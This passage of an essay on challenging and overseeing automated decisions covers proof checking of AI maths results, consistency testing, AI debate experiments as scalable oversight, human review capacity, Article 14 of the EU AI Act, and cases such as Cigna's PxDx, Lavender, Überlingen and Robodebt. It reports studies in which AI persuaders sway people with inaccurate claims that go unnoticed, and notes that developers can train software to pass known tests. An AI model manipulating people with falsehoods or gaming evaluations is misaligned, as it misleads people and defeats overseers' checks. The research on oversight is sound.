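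All ten of the August results came with a Lean certificate, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts in its much larger October release into 372 families, each of which could include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results were formalised, leaving roughly 216 without a machine-checked proof. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors.

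The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew all failed because of one sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The proof assistant Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI told the press that its own audit had found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

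For the unformalised results, readers must still rely on specialists, who have limited time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

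A certificate also verifies only the claim that someone chose to check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that formalisation can't establish whether a result is new or important. People outside the company that built the system also have to be able to run the check. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics, but Hindustan Times reports that it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is released, outsiders can't check the claim.

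Few decisions about people can be fully proved correct, but an operator can often prove that a decision met certain conditions. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that lawyers and developers turn the relevant law into conditions that a computer can test, and discuss them with the people affected and, ideally, the regulator. When someone contests a decision, the operator retrieves the stored inputs and the software version used at the time, and checks whether the decision met every condition.

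One example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. One condition on the algorithm might be that cheaper seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, and another that prices in each tier must stay within 30% of their average over the previous five years. An inspector could check both without understanding how the algorithm sets fares.

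But nobody can prove that 30% is the right limit, and whoever chose it would have settled part of the dispute in advance. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. They also suggest that if a regulator has approved the conditions, proof that the operator met them is enough to dismiss a complaint. That would be unfair to a claimant who thinks the conditions misstate the law, so a tribunal should still be able to examine the conditions.

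At the benefits agency, a check of this kind could confirm that the software applied the 50-metre test to the days listed in the file, but not that the file was accurate.

### Changing facts that should not matter

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, varying the names at random. CVs with names common among white Americans drew about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. The economists could show that employers were treating applicants unfairly, even though the economists did not know who would have done any of the jobs best.

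A tribunal can have an agency's software tested by changing a fact that the law treats as irrelevant, such as a surname or the order of the documents in a file. Testers copy real files, change only that fact and run both versions. Suppose they do this with 1,000 files and 40 pairs get different decisions. Both versions of a claim have the same legal merits, so at least one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong. At least 40 of the 2,000 decisions, or 2%, are therefore wrong, even if nobody can tell which ones. In general, if the two decisions differ in a share *d* of the pairs, the error rate across both versions is at least *d*/2.

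The testers should also run some files twice unchanged, to see how often the decision changes by chance. If 38 of 1,000 unchanged files also got two different decisions, the surname probably had little effect. The claimants would still have a complaint, since chance would have decided some of their claims.

Some tests use facts that do matter. New evidence that a claimant's pain has got worse should never reduce her chance of an award. If the system puts her chance of being unable to walk 20 metres at 50% and her chance of being unable to walk 50 metres at 44%, at least one figure must be wrong, because anyone who can't walk 20 metres can't walk 50 either.

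Consistency tests fit decisions that an agency makes in large numbers under rules, such as discrimination law, that say what it must ignore. They can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. For example, a system that refused every claim would pass any test of whether surnames affect its decisions. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the software to pass them. People may also disagree about what is irrelevant, and the law has to settle that before testing can start. A postcode shouldn't affect anyone's entitlement, but it may explain why a claimant has seen a specialist only once.

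### Giving each side an AI advocate

Readers who can't check a proof can ask another AI about it. A mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's October results, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile ones as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the mathematics then has two conflicting AI answers and no way to choose between them. Researchers have tested whether people choose better when the two sides have to answer each other, a procedure called debate.

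In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned 507 people to five conditions. The participants had no expertise in the topics, which were little-known scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words, and the person chose again. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which could be false, and the person could question it.

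| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debate and one person judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two AIs debate and a group votes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but people judging alone were still wrong in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw debates also began ten points below those who heard one advocate, so they had more room to improve. Voting seems promising, but discussing the case after the debate brought no further gain. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements reached that level. A tribunal could decide the high-confidence cases and ask for more evidence in the rest.

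Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An agency that replaced its human judges with a cheap model might do worse than if it had held no debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain when an AI judge benefits from debate. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with answers that a computer could check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic. The judge's performance was measured by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Debate raised this score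 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on an advocate, a tribunal could still ask whether the advocate is better than the tribunal at spotting errors and whether the tribunal will check what the advocate says. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit, so one good critique of a refusal may help nearly as much as a long hearing.

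Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of winning for a given gap in ability, but the overseer's chances fell in all four as the system grew stronger.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Early experiments used reading-comprehension questions, and as Carro and colleagues recount, short debates did not help at first. Debate then did better than a single advocate when the advocates could read a text that the judge could not see, since they could quote the decisive passage. The advantage was much less reliable when the judge could also see the text. A disability tribunal falls somewhere between these two cases, because it has the claimant's 400-page medical file but may not have time to read it.

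Unlike Carro and colleagues' debates, a tribunal hearing doesn't guarantee that one side has the right answer. If the claimant's advocate runs on the same model as the agency's system, the two would be no more independent than Goldman's guru and his disciples. The advocate may miss whatever the agency's system missed, and the two may argue over the claimant's prescriptions while both are wrong about her illness.

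### When the better advocate has the worse case

A tribunal that hears advocates may reward persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

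The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

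The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They were more worried that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

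These experiments don't refute the ones on debate, because they measured changes of opinion on political questions, which may have no right answer, and nobody argued the other side. But a claimant also hears only one side when she reads a fluent defence of the decision to refuse her claim and has no help in answering it. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, too slowly to help in a tribunal that rules the same afternoon.

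Both sets of experiments suggest some safeguards for a tribunal. It can limit each side to a few hundred words, as Carro and colleagues did, and ignore any factual claim that doesn't cite a page the tribunal can look up. It should also make sure the claimant's advocate is as capable as the agency's. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence may go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for.

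Giving both sides the same model provides equal access but not independence, because both sides then share the model's blind spots. The tribunal could instead use comparable models from two developers, then run the argument again with the models swapped. If the claimant wins only with one of the models, the result reflects the difference between the models more than the merits of her claim.

### One disputed claim

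Suppose a second claimant has an illness that comes and goes. Her file is accurate, unlike that of the woman with the old exercise class. But the system refuses her because it estimates that she has a 40% chance of meeting the 50-metre test, based on a pattern in her prescriptions and clinic visits that her own doctor can't interpret.

The tribunal starts with what it can check mechanically. It has the agency rerun the claim with the original inputs and software version, and confirms that the software applied the 50-metre test to what the claimant can do on most days rather than on her best day. She therefore has no grounds to complain about the rule it applied. If the check had failed, she could have won without anyone examining her health.

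Next, the tribunal has testers alter the file. Changing her surname and reordering the documents barely changes the estimate. Then they add a genuine new letter from her hospital, which reports that she now falls more often and needs weekly physiotherapy. The estimate drops to 33%. The system may be treating the extra appointments as a sign that she is active. Whatever the cause, worse health should not count against her, so the tribunal has good reason to give the output little weight in her case, though it still doesn't know whether she qualifies.

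That is partly something people can observe. She agrees to wear a monitor for four weeks while the agency pays her provisionally, and both sides settle in advance what will count as walking 50 metres. She manages it on 11 of the 28 days and fails on 17. This supports her, but not strongly. Someone who could walk that far on half of all days would fail on 17 or more about one time in six by chance, and more often if her bad days come in runs. She might also walk less because she knows the agency is watching. The tribunal could extend the test, or compare the result with the dates of her hospital visits.

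Each side's AI advocate then gets 300 words. The agency's advocate points out that the monitor recorded nothing on two mornings. The claimant's advocate cites a page of the file showing that she was in hospital both mornings. The members look up the page, which takes a minute and requires no medical training.

The judges still have to decide about the days when the claimant covered the distance but had to lie down for the rest of the afternoon. No monitor or proof can settle whether the law should count that as being able to walk 50 metres, so they have to interpret the statute, give their reasons and let a higher court correct them. If they still can't tell whether she qualifies, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Parliament can require claimants to prove that they qualify or require the agency to prove that they don't, and its choice will decide whether errors in doubtful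 cases are wrong refusals or wrong awards.

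## Fitting oversight into the time a decision takes

The tribunal in the last example could spend four weeks collecting readings from one claimant's monitor. A car's emergency braking system has to act almost at once, and the benefits agency has to deal with 400 claims every working day. Three separate limits determine whether a person can usefully check a decision:

- *Decision time* is the time between the system reaching its output and the decision taking effect.
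- *Assessment time* is how long a person needs to judge one output properly.
- *The queue* is the number of decisions waiting for somebody to judge them.

Hiring more people won't help if assessing a decision takes longer than the time available to make it. A thousand observers could not judge any faster than one whether a car should brake. If the problem is instead a backlog of claims, postponing decisions helps only briefly, because new claims keep arriving at the same rate.

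### How many reviewers the agency needs

To find the number of reviewers, multiply the number of cases by the hours each one takes, then divide by the hours one person works in a year. With 1,500 working hours a year, the sums are as follows:

| What people review | Cases a year | Time for each | Total hours | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim | 100,000 | 30 minutes | 50,000 | 33 |
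| Contested refusals | 3,000 | 3 hours | 9,000 | 6 |
| Every claim in a scheme 100 times larger | 10,000,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000,000 | About 3,300 |
| Contested refusals in the larger scheme | 300,000 | 3 hours | 900,000 | 600 |

Six people can therefore give each contested claim six times as much attention as 33 people could give to every claim.

The agency also needs some spare capacity. Thirty-three reviewers would fall 1,000 claims short each year, while 34 could review 2,000 more than the agency receives. But if claims doubled for a single month, 34 reviewers would take about four years to clear the extra 8,300, whereas 40 would take five months.

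An agency that can't afford this may shorten the reviews instead. If its six reviewers had to cover all 100,000 claims, they would have 5.4 minutes for each, and a medical file can run to 400 pages. A single reviewer would have 54 seconds. An auditor can calculate these averages from just the staff records and the number of decisions, without understanding disability or software. Reviewers might approve obvious cases quickly and spend an hour on each difficult one, so a short average doesn't prove that they are careless. The auditor should also ask how long they spent on individual cases.

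In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. These were small workshops about how people experienced the task, so they don't show which method catches the most errors.

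The agency could try something similar by having four reviewers spend an hour on each of the 5,000 claims closest to the threshold. They would miss any mistakes the system made confidently, so they should also review a random sample of the other claims. Whether the reviewers' changes would improve the decisions depends on the break-even calculation for human review.

### Four places for human judgment

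People can set rules before the system runs, approve each decision, stop the system while it is running, or review its decisions afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval to a gate and the power to intervene to a switch. A widely used scale of automation puts these next to each other, as if they differed only in degree. At one level the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. The difference becomes obvious when the person is off sick:

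| Place for judgment | At the benefits agency | If nobody does anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules fixed beforehand | Parliament forbids the system to refuse people with the rare illness | The system keeps to the limit |
| Approval of each decision | An official must sign every refusal | No refusal takes effect |
| Power to stop the system | A supervisor watches the day's refusals and can halt them | The refusals go out |
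| Review afterwards | A reviewer can reopen a refusal and order back payments | The refusal stands |

Emergency braking happens too fast for any human control except rules set beforehand. In Baum and Laux's example, nobody can intervene once the car has begun to brake, but someone can adjust in advance how sensitive the system is or how close an obstacle must be to trigger it. They count setting these rules as oversight, rather than just part of the design, only if people can inspect the results and revise the rules while the system remains in service.

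Baum and Laux describe review after a decision as a way to change later decisions, for example by retraining the system. A claimant who has already been refused also needs reversal or compensation. If the agency held the week's refusals until an official checked them on Friday, Baum and Laux would class the check as real-time oversight. Their classification depends on whether the official can act before a refusal takes effect, even if that is days after the system decides.

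Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared to monitor the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An official who signs whatever appears on her screen is part of the process that someone else has to oversee. Baum and Laux suggest having a separate person look for patterns across many decisions. That person might notice, for instance, that one official had approved 400 refusals in an hour.

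### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

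Which state is safe depends on what the system does. If the button at the benefits agency stopped all payments, a supervisor would hardly dare to press it. A safer design would keep paying existing awards and hold new refusals until the system was running again. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its safe state has to be another way of flying it.

The Article requires approval only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

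Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Caseload is part of that context, and even if a developer supplies an excellent screen for examining claims, the agency decides whether an official has 30 minutes or 30 seconds for each one. The EDPS suggests that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the operator should presume that the decisions are automated and arrange effective oversight accordingly. An agency could apply that presumption whenever its reviewers spend less time on a case than it takes to read the file.

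### Decisions that can wait and decisions that can be undone

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose giving a system less authority as the risk rises. A system could handle data entry alone and recommend products under human supervision, but in surgical robots and autonomous weapons it would only support a person who makes the final decision. This is a sensible default when a person has time to decide, but it is wrong for emergency braking, where the risk is high and no person can react in time. The choice of where to put human judgment should therefore also depend on whether the decision can wait and whether anyone can undo it.

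| | People can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can wait | Review afterwards, with a short delay if the first effects are serious | Approval by a person who has enough time to assess the case |
| It can't wait | Immediate action, a power to stop the system, and review afterwards | Rules fixed beforehand that limit where and how the system may act, with compensation for mistakes |

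A wrong decision is reversible in practice only if somebody corrects it before the harm becomes permanent. An agency can restore a disabled person's payments with a few keystrokes, but the money won't get her home back if her landlord has already evicted her. If a tenant can miss one month's rent before eviction proceedings begin, a two-week review can protect her, but a six-month review would come too late.

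### Insurance refusals in about a second

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records obtained by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

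At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to keep 200 doctors busy for the two months. But the decisions could usually have waited a week because, as Cigna pointed out, the patients had already received their care, so the only question was who would pay.

The main constraint was the cost of doctors' time. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Refusing a claim to save that amount was worthwhile only if nobody spent much time on it. Making refusals cheaper therefore also led Cigna to refuse more claims.

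A refusal to pay can be reversed, so review afterwards might have been enough if patients had used it and it had been quick. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test. The test showed that he lacked vitamin D, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of the deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients with a bill of that size would have his medical knowledge or patience.

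Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Patients sued, and in March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so when they used PxDx. The court held that this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even have overseen the algorithm.

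At that stage, the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it hasn't found that Cigna did any of this. It also held that three of the patients couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had stated that everyone refused through PxDx received a particular kind of letter, and these three had not received one. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions about these patients broke federal benefits law. The case was still open on 30 October 2026, when the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

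### Military targets in about twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

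The military disputes this picture and says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. The 20-second figure is one anonymous source's estimate and doesn't show how long other officers took. The Cigna figure, by contrast, came from company records of hundreds of thousands of refusals.

If the account is accurate, the check could catch only the mistake of marking a woman. An officer could not learn in 20 seconds whether a man belonged to an armed group or merely shared a name or a phone with someone who did. Nobody can undo a killing, so the person deciding needs enough time to examine the evidence.

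The officers' account suggests that some of that time was available. They said a second system tracked the people Lavender had marked so that the army could strike when they were at home. Whether a man belongs to an armed group doesn't usually change in the minutes before a strike, so analysts could investigate that when his name first went on the list. Only facts that can change quickly, such as whether he is in the building and who is with him, would have to wait until just before the strike.

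The number of targets remained a problem. An Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", The Conversation reports. Whether it is feasible depends on the pace. If 30,000 names each needed ten hours of work, 200 analysts could finish in a year, but not in a few weeks. Commanders could therefore have made time for a proper review by authorising fewer strikes. Fortune (2024) notes that the military had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

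### A five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. According to a joint report that September by the federal securities and futures regulators, a large investor began using an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. High-speed trading firms were soon passing contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their purchases exceeded their sales by only about 200.

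One second later, the exchange's software detected that further automatic sales could push the price down sharply and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise, although the investor's program kept selling until about 2:51. The timing suggests that the pause gave buyers a chance to return, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

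No official could have assessed the market and ordered that pause in time. People had made the decision earlier, when they wrote the rule that triggered it. They also had a role afterwards, when the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares that evening. Those trades had taken place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. The exchanges could reverse them because they had a record of every trade, but the 60% cutoff was rather arbitrary, and someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price had to bear the loss.

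American exchanges later adopted a longer pause for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes, which gives people time to look for an obvious error or place new orders. But on 24 August 2015 the rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, and traders struggled to value investment funds while they couldn't trade some of the shares those funds held.

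Stopping one firm's software can be harder than pausing a whole market, because somebody at the firm has to understand what has gone wrong. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff had enough time to press a stop button during those 45 minutes, but they didn't know what to stop, and they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working correctly.

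### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigators' report gives the sequence to the second:

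| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both crews received a warning about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 | The system told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Russian crew |
| 13 | The DHL crew reported by radio that they were descending |
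| 0 | The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board |

The Russian crew followed the controller's instructions and the DHL crew followed the system's, so both aircraft descended. The controller couldn't see the system's instructions on his screen. If both crews had followed the system, the aircraft would probably have missed each other.

The investigators criticised the international rules on using the system as incomplete and partly contradictory. The pilots had seconds to decide whether to trust a person or a machine, a question the authorities should have settled years before. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew still flies the plane, but regulators have already decided which instruction takes priority.

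Understaffing also contributed to the accident. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and he was also guiding a delayed flight to another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning on his equipment. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him. He had more than 43 seconds to separate the aircraft, but his other work took up most of that time.

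In some emergencies, unlike Überlingen, people need to override the machine. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The EDPS describes how the pilots, who had little information about the software and inadequate training, struggled to override it. The US House transportation committee found that official guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds. An operator that relies on someone to stop a system should measure how long ordinary users take to respond when they aren't expecting a fault, and change the design if they take too long.

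### When slowing down costs lives

Requiring a person's approval can do serious harm. If a controller had to confirm every collision-avoidance command, people would die in collisions that happened before he finished reading. Even at the benefits agency, a four-week wait for approval would delay 68,800 correct awards a year, many of them to people who need the money for food.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, makes a military version of the objection, arguing that a side that waits for human decisions may lose to an adversary that lets its machines act alone. Its best evidence comes from computer security. Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, follows the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell to a month in 2025, then to a week and to a day in 2026, so a defender who takes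 two days to approve a repair may now be too late.

The article also discusses what the human reviewer does. If she repeats all the AI's work, there is little point in using the AI. If she merely approves its output, the operator loses time without gaining safety. More time doesn't always solve this. The article mentions a Microsoft program in which engineers in China maintained US government systems while American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so giving them another hour would have helped little.

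These are good reasons to abandon approval for some decisions, but not every time an operator wants to work faster. Cigna had no emergency or attacker that required it to act quickly. Before accepting the objection, an overseer should ask who sets the pace and what would happen if the decision came an hour or a week later.

When speed does matter, the operator can often let a decision take effect provisionally. Software that suspects an attack can disconnect a computer from the network at once, and a person can reconnect it an hour later if the alarm was false. Deleting the computer's files can wait until a person approves it. A similar delay can protect people who already receive benefits. Suppose the agency's system recommends stopping 5,000 awards a year and is wrong about 300 of them. If the agency keeps paying for four weeks while officials check, 300 people avoid losing their income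 by mistake, and 4,700 receive four weeks of payments they weren't entitled to. Parliament can decide whether that is worth the cost, or continue payments only for people who contest the decision.

The operator can also narrow what the system may do alone. A braking system can stop the car without being allowed to choose its destination. Similarly, the agency's system could award benefits immediately but not refuse them, so the 68,800 people with correct awards would not have to wait. The Cipher Brief article proposes that operators either slow a system down or narrow its scope until people can really review it. Under its proposal, operators who do neither should admit that the system is autonomous and hold the people who authorised it responsible.

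An organization can limit delay to steps that nobody can undo. Suppose a security team's AI proposes 200 software repairs a week, and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours. If the team can undo 180 of the repairs by restoring the previous version, it can install those immediately and spend ten hours reviewing the other 20 before installing them. An attacker might exploit one of those 20 flaws during the review, so the team still has to weigh that risk against the damage a bad repair could do.

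This is hardest to apply to weapons, because a strike can be both urgent and irreversible. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea can act alone under narrow rules, since it has seconds to respond and is unlikely to hit anyone. An army choosing which people to kill from a list compiled over weeks has time to check the list, even if its enemy moves faster. Some cases fall in between, such as a brief chance to strike a commander in a crowded street. Waiting for confirmation means losing that chance and perhaps a military advantage, but an army that doesn't wait will sometimes kill people it would otherwise have spared.

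When a stock exchange pauses trading, it stops every firm at once, so no firm loses to a competitor that kept going. No equivalent body can stop the armies of rival states, and each state may fear that the others will ignore an agreed limit. They would need a way to verify compliance, which is difficult when the limit concerns how long an officer looks at a screen.

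## Keeping public control over the system as a whole

Appeals, approvals and stop buttons work only on decisions that somebody questions or is watching. In the benefits agency's year, nobody contests 900 of the wrong refusals or any of the 1,200 wrong awards, which together are 70% of the system's errors. Parliament can't judge the system from its appeals, because the people who appeal are not a fair sample of claimants. Someone has to examine the system's work as a whole, and someone with power over the agency has to act on the findings.

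### What an audit can find

A random audit of 1,000 decisions can show that the system makes fewer errors than the officials did. If the audit finds errors in 3% of the decisions, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. Doubling that gives the usual margin of error, about one percentage point either way. The margin would be almost the same if the sample came from a scheme that decided ten million claims.

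That margin is too wide to detect a slow decline. If the error rate rose to 4% the next year, 1,000 more people would get a wrong decision, yet two audits of this size would usually fail to distinguish the rise from chance. The auditor would need to check about 5,300 cases each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

An overall error rate also hides higher error rates in small groups. Suppose 500 claimants have medical records in a foreign language, and the system is wrong about 20% of them. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would include about five of these people, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of the system's errors about them. The auditor would have to re-examine about 40,000 randomly chosen decisions to reach 200 members of the group. If she draws 200 directly from the 500, she can measure their error rate to within about four percentage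 points.

She has to suspect a group before she can test it. She can list likely groups in advance, but the more she tests, the more will show bad results by chance, so she should draw a second sample from any group that stands out. Complaints can help her choose which groups to test, because an advice centre that has seen a dozen similar refusals may notice a pattern before any statistician does.

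A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about nine of the 900 uncontested wrong refusals. The people affected by the other 891 depend on the agency to trace the causes and reopen similar cases.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and hundreds of tribunal decisions against its method failed to stop it. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes how it worked:

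1. Software took the income that a person's employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered.
2. It compared these averages with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If she appeared to have received too much benefit, the department asked her to explain the difference.
4. If she didn't reply, or the explanation didn't satisfy the department, it assumed that she owed the money and added a 10% fee.

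A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work and then claim benefits for six months without working. If her employer's record covers the whole year, averaging assigns her an income of A$500 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. Previously, a compliance officer reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked the employer for details, but under Robodebt the student had to disprove the figure herself.

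Anyone with a calculator could have found the fault, and government lawyers found it before the scheme began, advising in December 2014 that the law required using the income a person had actually received each fortnight. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the official inquiry's finding that the proposal put to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change.

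People could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. According to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney held that the method itself was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, but the department kept using the method and did not tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases.

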